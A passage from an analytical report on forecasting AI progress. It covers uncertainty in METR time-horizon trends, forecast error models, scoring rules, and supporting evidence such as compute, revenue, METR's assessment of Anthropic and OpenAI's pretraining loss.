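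Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's figures for March and October can support or contradict this conclusion, depending on how one fits the success curve. Fitting each month separately makes October's curve flatter. One can instead give both curves the same steepness, here the average of the two. Alexander Barry found that a shared steepness predicted METR's own results best.

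| Horizon and method | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate curves | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 80%, separate curves | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, shared steepness | 37 minutes | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| 80%, shared steepness | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

If the success curves are assumed to be equally steep, OpenAI's agents improved at almost exactly METR's latest rate, so the gap stayed constant. If the curves are allowed to differ in steepness, the gap widened slightly at 50% success and a great deal at 80%. The 80% horizons are much shorter than any of the tasks behind the calculation, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Changes in the tasks that researchers delegated could also have produced either pattern.

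Comparing OpenAI's internal data with the whole industry's benchmark trend can also mislead. The industry's best score can diverge from OpenAI's internal results simply because another company has taken the lead. In a recent comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the ECI's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and its models have since improved faster than OpenAI's.

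There is still good reason to expect the gap between benchmark scores and real work to widen somewhat, because the speed-up that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. METR's maintainer study also suggests that the gap will widen, but METR's messiness ratings and most of its comparisons between fields suggest that it is roughly constant.

The choice between these readings greatly affects long-range forecasts. If the 80% horizon is extended with a shared steepness, OpenAI's agents would reliably complete month-long research tasks by spring 2029. With separate curves, the date is 2041. At 50% success, the two methods give mid-2028 and mid-2029, a year or more after the benchmark trend reaches month-long tasks.

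## How should a trend be turned into a forecast with honest uncertainty?

A forecaster should treat a fitted trend as an approximation that holds only if progress keeps its recent pace and the benchmark keeps measuring in the same way. The data can support a claim like "if time horizons keep doubling every four months and METR's tasks stay comparable, AI will reach month-long tasks in spring 2027". Dropping the "if" makes the claim much stronger, and the forecaster then has to judge how likely each condition is to hold.

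Trends are most useful for short-range forecasts. Both conditions are more likely to hold for six months than for six years, and a wrong growth rate causes little error over a short period.

A trend forecast is also a good starting point for adjustment. Someone who knows that past scores came from weak scaffolds can raise the forecast to account for that, which a formula can't do. Recording the unadjusted forecast and the adjustment separately makes it possible to check later whether the adjustment helped. Cotra's upward adjustment in January 2026 was in the right direction but, judging by METR's provisional November figures, too small.

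### The line and the next result

A confidence interval for a trend line shows how precisely the data determine the line. A prediction interval shows where a single future result is likely to fall. It is always wider, because individual results scatter around the line. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the variances at a future date d* are

line: s² × (1/n + (d* − d̄)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

next result: s² × (1 + 1/n + (d* − d̄)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

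Here n is the number of models, the dᵢ are their release dates, d̄ is the average date and s is the typical distance of a result from the line. The two variances differ only by the extra 1 in the second. With enough well-spread data the first shrinks towards zero, but the extra 1 keeps the second from falling below s². Testing more models can therefore make the line very precise while leaving the next model's result nearly as hard to predict as before.

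For models since 2023, METR gives a doubling time of 131 days on its January 2026 tasks, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, the central estimate gives 37 hours a year later, and the ends of the interval give 26 and 57 hours. That range is too narrow, because the measurement of Opus 4.5's horizon could be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction, and so could the measurement of whichever model leads a year later. If these two errors and the error in the doubling time are independent, the interval widens to between 13 and 106 hours, which still doesn't account for any real departure from the trend.

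### What past technologies show about forecast errors

A regression line treats each departure from the trend as temporary, so an unusually good model this year has no bearing on where next year's models start. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model in which departures last:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost at step t, μ is the average change per step (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with variance σ². Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Each shock shifts all later values, so shocks accumulate.

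To forecast τ steps ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift, μ̂. The actual value will be the latest value plus τ times the true drift plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ)

The estimate μ̂ is the average of the last m changes, so its variance is σ²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which makes σ²τ²/m. The τ future shocks add a variance of σ²τ. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add up:

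error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose each step is a quarter and m is 24, or six years of data, about the span of METR's original series. One year ahead, τ is 4 and the variance is σ²(4 + 16/24), or 4.7σ². Three years ahead, τ is 12 and the variance is σ²(12 + 144/24), or 18σ². The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, grows from 2.2σ to 4.2σ. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a seventh of the variance after one year and a third after three.

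If time horizons typically strayed from their average growth by half a doubling per quarter (a made-up but plausible figure), a forecast would typically be off by a factor of about two after one year and more than four after three. A 95% interval at three years would run from about one-eighteenth of the central forecast to 18 times it.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They repeatedly took a past date, estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A good explanation is that shocks are correlated, so one fast year tends to follow another. When they allowed for this, the formula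 matched the errors well. With the best-fitting correlation, the variances in the example above become 7.8σ² and 33σ².

Their forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. Most of these technologies therefore seem to have improved at fairly stable rates. AI has been different recently, because the shorter windows gave better forecasts of METR's horizons for 2026.

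There are two reasons to expect larger errors for AI. First, Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also less predictable, with yearly shocks roughly three quarters as large as the yearly improvement. The fastest in their set was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms. METR's horizons, doubling every 131 days, grow by 1.9 a year on the same scale. The comparison is loose because horizons are measured in hours of work and costs in dollars, but it gives no reason to expect AI to be steadier than transistors. Second, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved over their whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones those would be, so the test probably makes trends look somewhat more dependable than they are.

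Progress can also come in bursts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million product records for electronic components. Among the 29 capabilities they examined closely, 78% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. Bursts such as the 2022 jump in MATH scores matter most for forecasts of the next release or two. Farmer and Lafond simulated occasional very large shocks and found that they mainly increased short-range errors, because large and small shocks average out over many steps.

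### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the measurements as exact. In this method, the estimated drift is just the difference between the latest value and the value m steps earlier, divided by m. If the latest value is too high by an amount e, the starting point is too high by e and the drift by e/m, so the forecast is too high by

e × (1 + τ/m)

Overestimating the latest model's horizon by one doubling makes a three-year forecast 1.5 doublings too high with 24 quarters of data, and four doublings too high with only four quarters. A forecaster who uses a short window to capture a recent speed-up therefore relies heavily on the newest measurement, which in METR's case is usually the least certain.

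The formula also assumes that the drift never changes. The technologies in the test had some trend breaks, so the measured errors include their effects, but a break larger than any in those records would produce larger errors. The formula also does not account for revisions to a benchmark or the gap between a test and real work. INET Oxford, the economics institute where Farmer and Lafond work, has a new programme that will cover the performance of AI as well as energy technologies, so similar tests on AI may follow.

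### An error budget for month-long tasks

An error budget lists the sources of error in a forecast and how far each could move the date. The one below is for a February 2026 forecast of when AI will reach a horizon of 167 hours, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The slower growth rate corresponds to the original doubling time of seven months, and the faster one to the 3.6 months from METR's November update.

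| Item | Doublings | Months, at 3.6 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 12 to 167 hours | 3.8 | 14 | 27 |
| Twofold error in the horizon | ±1 | ±4 | ±7 |
| Illustration: real work lags 33-fold | +5 | +18 | +35 |

A twofold error in level is realistic, given the error bars that METR (2026) reports and the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler.

For the benchmark date, the growth rate is the largest source of error because it moves the date by 13 months. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the doubling time is between 3.6 and 7 months, and a 95% chance that the starting horizon is right to within a factor of two. If the two errors are independent, the growth rate contributes about 70% of the variance, and the 90% interval for the date runs from 13 to 28 months. Adding the worst cases gives 10 to 34 months, which is too wide because the two errors are rarely extreme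 at once. But the errors aren't fully independent. If METR overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon, it probably overestimated recent growth too, and both mistakes make the forecast date too early. The interval should therefore be somewhat wider than 13 to 28 months.

If the question is about real work, the gap between benchmark and workplace can matter more than everything else. Naam calculated a 33-fold ratio, which adds about five doublings and brings the total to 8.8, or 32 to 62 months. This is only an illustration, because the ratio is disputed and may not stay constant. Forecasters should not routinely add five doublings, but a forecaster who says "month-long tasks" without saying whose tasks leaves out a larger uncertainty than any statistical one.

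New results reduce the forecast's uncertainty. From GPT-6 Astra's horizon, only about two doublings remain, so the choice of growth rate moves the forecast date by seven months instead of 13.

### Weighting several curves

The choice of curve is a further source of error, and the usual way to include it is to fit several curves and combine their forecasts. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities that each curve gives for reaching the target by a certain date, the combined probability is

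P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

where the weights w add up to 1. This averages probabilities instead of dates, so the more the curves disagree, the wider the combined interval becomes. It also copes with a curve that never reaches the target.

The four curves that Jonas Moss fitted to METR's results show how much a forecast can depend on the weight given to each curve. The probability of a one-month horizon by the end of September 2028 is about 50% on the steady exponential, at least 90% on each of the two accelerating curves and close to zero on the saturating one. Equal weights give a combined probability of about 60%. If the saturating curve gets a weight of only 5% and the others share the rest equally, the combined probability is about 75%.

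Ideally, each curve's weight reflects how well it predicted results it hadn't been fitted to, the same distance ahead as the forecast. Moss found that the data hardly distinguish the four curves, so here the weights are mostly a judgement about whether a plateau is near. The forecaster should publish the weights and show how the forecast changes under other reasonable choices.

Averaging forecasts from several curves can't remove an error they all share. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts from Moore's law, in which cost falls at a steady rate over time, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage whenever total production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

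If k forecasts each have an error variance v, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging four forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Curves fitted to METR's horizons all use the same tasks, human times and models, so their errors are probably highly correlated.

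### Backtesting from frozen dates

A backtest for AI could start in January 2025, use only what forecasters could have known then to predict the next 12 months, and then move forward one quarter and repeat. It must use the figures as first published, because METR's January 2026 revision changed the horizons of older models and forecasters didn't have those revised figures. Similarly, a candidate curve invented to explain the speed-up of 2024 shouldn't get credit for predicting it.

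Overlapping forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. For example, two forecasts for the end of 2026, one made in January and one in April, are affected by most of the same shocks. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by simulating many data sets from their model, each the same size as the real one. They ran the same forecasts on each and checked whether the real errors were typical of the simulated ones.

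Farmer and Lafond also pooled the technologies, because many had only 15 or 20 years of data, too little to test a forecasting method on each one alone. AI forecasters could pool benchmarks in the same way, but they would gain less, because one strong new model can raise the scores on every benchmark at once. No single event had that effect on transistors and Japanese beer, which were both in Farmer and Lafond's data.

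### Scoring the forecasts

A proper scoring rule is one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score is a simple example. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster really believes the probability is q, the expected score is

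q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer given, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by setting p equal to q. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 for answering 70% and 0.30 for answering 100%, where lower is better.

Scoring by the plain distance between p and o rewards overconfidence. The same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 for the honest answer and a better score, 0.30, for claiming certainty.

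Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, so a method can rank differently under the two rules. Alexander Barry's comparison of success curves for METR used both kinds of score, and the same curve came first on both.

Intervals should be scored on their width as well as on how often they contain the outcome, because anyone can capture the outcome with a very wide interval. A proper scoring rule for a 95% interval adds its width to 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, so lower scores are better. In 2025, Pimpale and colleagues gave a 93-month interval for when models would match the human reference score on RE-Bench. The outcome fell inside, so their score is 93. A 24-month interval that missed by one month would have scored 64, but one that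 missed by two months would have scored 104.

### Deciding in advance when to drop the trend

Forecasters should write down which observations would make them abandon a trend before they see the results, because almost any surprise is easy to explain afterwards. Even if the trend is sound, about one result in ten will fall outside a 90% prediction interval, so a single miss is only a reason to check the trend. Two misses in a row on the same side would happen about 0.5% of the time if misses were independent, and somewhat more often if shocks come in runs. After two such misses, it is reasonable to refit the trend or drop it.

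A forecaster could set such limits for METR's chart now. Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every seven months gives 98 hours by June 2027, and doubling every 3.6 months gives 226. If METR can compare the best models from those two dates to within a factor of two, a June 2027 horizon below about 50 hours would be evidence against even the slower rate, and one above about 450 hours would be evidence against even the faster rate.

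The list should also include failures of the benchmark. METR's May notice about horizons above 16 hours was a good reason to stop extending the January series, regardless of the pace of progress. Given Kinniment and colleagues' warning about measurement, this may happen again soon.

### What a dated forecast should report

Costa lists six things that a forecast with a date should include at a minimum. The right-hand column applies them to the forecast of month-long tasks.

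| What to report | Example for METR's time horizons |
|---|---|
| The target, the population it applies to and the exact quantity to be estimated | First public model with a 50% horizon of 167 working hours on METR's tasks |
| The benchmark's version, the history of its items and the link between versions | The November 2026 tasks, and how to convert horizons from the January tasks |
| The model, scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget | The setup behind each horizon on the chart |
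| The observations that support the trend, and how the forecaster treats missing ones | The models used in the fit, and notable ones that METR didn't measure |
| The origin of the data, how far sources depend on each other and any independent replications | One organization supplied all the horizons |
| A backtest with frozen rules, scored by a proper scoring rule or by how often intervals contain the outcome | Forecasts from past dates, including periods after METR changed its tasks |

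A forecaster can write most of this down in an afternoon. The fifth item, the dependence on METR, is harder because the forecaster can only disclose it and widen the interval. Costa mainly worries that readers assume a narrow band around a trend line covers errors in the benchmark, the test conditions and the sources, when it covers none of them.

### Are such wide intervals any use?

An interval of several years is too wide to guide some decisions. For example, nobody can use the error budget above to choose between launching a product in spring 2027 and waiting until that autumn.

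Many decisions need much less precision. Suppose that preparing for an event costs C and being unprepared costs L if it happens. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the event is greater than C/L. If being unprepared costs ten times as much as preparing, the threshold is 10%, so preparing is worthwhile whether the true probability is 40% or 80%. If preparing costs 60% of the potential loss, it is worthwhile at 80% but not at 40%, and a better forecast would be worth paying for.

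The 13-to-28-month interval in the error budget implies roughly an 80% chance that AI would reach month-long benchmark tasks within two years of February 2026. Allowing for a possible plateau lowers that chance but is unlikely to bring it as low as 10%. A regulator who needed two years to prepare therefore had good reason to start at once, even though the date was uncertain by more than a year.

In an example from energy forecasting, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050. Although the ends of this 90% interval differ by a factor of 16, they could still conclude that even the most aggressive scenarios from the main climate and energy bodies are too pessimistic about solar.

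Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defense planners already work this way when they plan for a serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. The researchers also advise setting triggers for reassessment. In one of their examples, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI completed software projects of several weeks on its own.

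However, they make a fair criticism of most forecasts, whether the intervals are narrow or wide. Learning that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a policy would change that chance. They suggest asking conditional questions, such as how the timeline would differ under another level of investment. We can't answer this from a line fitted to scores and release dates, because the line contains no information about what drives the scores.

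## What evidence should be weighed alongside a benchmark trend?

Forecasters should weigh a benchmark trend alongside evidence that doesn't share its weaknesses. The main candidates are figures on computing power and money, arguments about how hard tasks are, surveys, records of real use, data from inside AI companies and achievements that no benchmark measures. When METR (2025) planned its industry-wide risk assessments, it listed extrapolation as only one of several sources. The other sources have their own weaknesses, and many depend on the same few datasets.

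### Computing power and research effort

Input trends track what companies put into their models, such as computing power, money and researchers' time. Unlike a line through past scores, they can show whether a cause of progress is about to run out. For example, using an OpenAI chart, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts token spending by the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use at about $7,500 a day in mid-August 2026, double the figure five weeks earlier. Ten more doublings at that pace would take about a year and bring the bill to more than $7 million a day for one researcher. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of the list price, growth this fast can't last long.

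Inputs such as training compute predict ability only loosely. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training. Someone forecasting from training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than GPT-4.5.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls as methods improve. Researchers often infer performance from benchmark scores, so if later models have seen more of the test questions, or trained on more tasks like them, the methods will seem to have improved more than they did.

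### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

Trends are least useful for tasks that AI can't yet do at all, because scores that stay near zero show no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that forecasters should ask how much computing power and training data such tasks require. Erdil accepted that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level.

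Past forecasters often went wrong by assuming that future AI would be a better version of the current kind. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks whose steps a programmer could spell out. Deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks whose steps nobody can spell out. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng drew up a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation.

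Erdil's own estimate starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI companies passed that amount of training compute around 2023, and for most tasks they also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. On this argument, they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimated that finding one would take somewhere between the computing power developers had already used, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ operations for the whole of evolution.

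With no better information, Erdil spread the probability evenly over the 15 powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. If total computing grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the search covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true chance was higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

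The result depends heavily on the range. With an upper limit of 10⁴⁰, the same method gives 30% before the halving, and we have no data for choosing between the limits. The argument is more useful for predicting the order in which abilities will arrive. Erdil expected AI to reach human level first at tasks where it has plenty of data and evolution gave people no especially efficient method, so scientific reasoning should come before physical skills. AI's mathematical work in 2026 fits this order, although models' mathematics scores were already rising fast when Erdil wrote.

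### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and tournaments record what people expect. Respondents can consider milestones that no benchmark covers, and they can allow for known flaws in a test, as forecasters did for RE-Bench in 2025. But most respondents have seen the benchmark charts, so their answers partly reflect the same trend. Their answers may also be out of date, like those of the superforecasters who missed Minerva's results in 2022.

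AI companies also survey their own staff about how useful their models are. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

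In a later survey, four of 18 Anthropic staff thought that Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. That is 22%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 45%. Even that range assumes that the respondents were typical of the staff and judged the model correctly.

### Field trials, usage records and revenue

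Field trials and usage records come closest to real work, so they are the best check on whether benchmark results carry over to it. Field trials are slow and hard to keep unbiased, as METR found when developers refused to do some of their tasks without AI. Usage records are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it. METR (2026) separately cautioned that code production is difficult to convert into research productivity. It also listed self-reported productivity gains of about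 fourfold from one source and twofold from another, and both sources advised interpreting them very cautiously.

Revenue is useful evidence because customers pay for results rather than scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate could rise as Anthropic's share of revenue increased, even if neither company grew faster. For example, if OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts with a fifth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it starts with half.

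### Achievements outside benchmarks

Open problems in mathematics avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks. They don't saturate in the usual way, because harder problems are always available, and their answers can't be in the training data if nobody knew them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof.

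An achievement like this establishes a minimum for what AI can do and disproves any forecast that put such a result years away, whatever the benchmarks show. But it doesn't provide a rate of progress, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely say how many they tried. The budget was also far larger than any ordinary test's. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years.

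Even the protection against leaked answers is incomplete. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute affects how much of the discovery a forecaster should credit to the model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from inside a company can cover models the public hasn't seen and the reasons they improved. A METR team equivalent to two or three full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

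One analysis concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

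Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out.

The AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the old rate, which was therefore about 15 points a year. If the extra 14 points were a one-off jump, the index will rise by about 15 points next year, but if the pace has changed, it will rise by about 29. Using modified versions of METR's chart, dprkay found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. That would mean a rise of roughly 25 points next year, closer to METR's reading than to the old trend.

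METR also guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, though it called this substantially uncertain. Data on inputs helped with this estimate, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But the late-2025 part of the speed-up probably also had other causes, and AI still couldn't on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

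A rival explanation is that Anthropic got its large gains from reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. nostalgebraist, who compared the two companies' speed-ups, adds that nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024. On this view, Anthropic's faster pace comes from a single change that doesn't build on itself. If METR is right about the cause, better models will speed up the research that produces the next ones, and progress should accelerate further.

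Outsiders can't settle this because METR could not publish most of its key evidence. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and the explanation that one of its researchers favored. Readers of the public version can learn only that this explanation wasn't AI.

METR's conclusion is therefore partly testimony, so readers have to consider how credible METR is. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it relies on donations. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its finding somewhat more credible.

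Access also showed how much a public summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

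One way to check the estimate is to work out what it implies. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress is the product of training compute and better methods. If methods account for a share s of the normal growth rate, and compute keeps growing as before, then doubling the total rate requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

1 + 1/s

Methods would have to improve 3 times as fast if they account for half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they account for two thirds. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three, since AI may not explain the whole speed-up. Research also requires computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the gain from extra labor is only its square root, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers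 use up the easy ones.

Anthropic staff estimated in informal reports that AI makes them about 12 times as fast, which is surprisingly close to a tenfold gain. But such reports can be badly wrong, as METR's first developer trial showed. The match shows that a tenfold gain for researchers is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, but not that either happened.

Forecasters can't use the assessment to confirm that benchmarks reflect real ability, because the AECI is itself made of benchmarks, many of them close to saturation. The assessment also covers only one company, so they can't apply its figure to the whole industry.

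### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model a passage, looks up the probability it gave to each correct next token, and averages the negative logarithms:

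loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct i-th token. Researchers also call this figure log-perplexity, and lower values are better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These models typically gave the correct token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively.

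In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss can keep falling after models have solved every task in a benchmark, and measuring it requires no human completion times or decision about what counts as a pass. OpenAI measured loss on its own unpublished code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, describes this code as a very good test because the staff know it isn't public.

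Loss does not measure the effects of later training, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed nearly all of this progress.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on other tests. That relationship no longer holds once companies add large amounts of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are ECI points, as they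 appear to be, the difference equals a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

The sevenfold figure is also less certain than it sounds. It comes from 13 models, only a few of which date from after the bend. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text was small, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which may affect comparisons between older and newer models. For similar reasons, loss figures from different companies aren't directly comparable.

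gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of research and unused computing power took effect at once. If so, a forecaster should average over the delay. Using METR's two slopes, the loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, which is 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

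Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate, or in about a year at the averaged rate. But nobody knows which abilities will appear there. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that so far no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Why one forecast gives 2027 and another 2050

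In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define its arrival roughly as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

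They took METR's figures to mean that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is about what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 on the AECI. They then tried several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, an AI's skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
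| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from METR's assessment or reports by Anthropic and its staff. The last method also comes close to treating METR's rough estimate as an exact measurement. When the group added the requirement of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026, the model gave a later date.

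The group had not expected such a large speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding progress up at least 1.7-fold by November. Bayes' rule shows how strong the new evidence has to be:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

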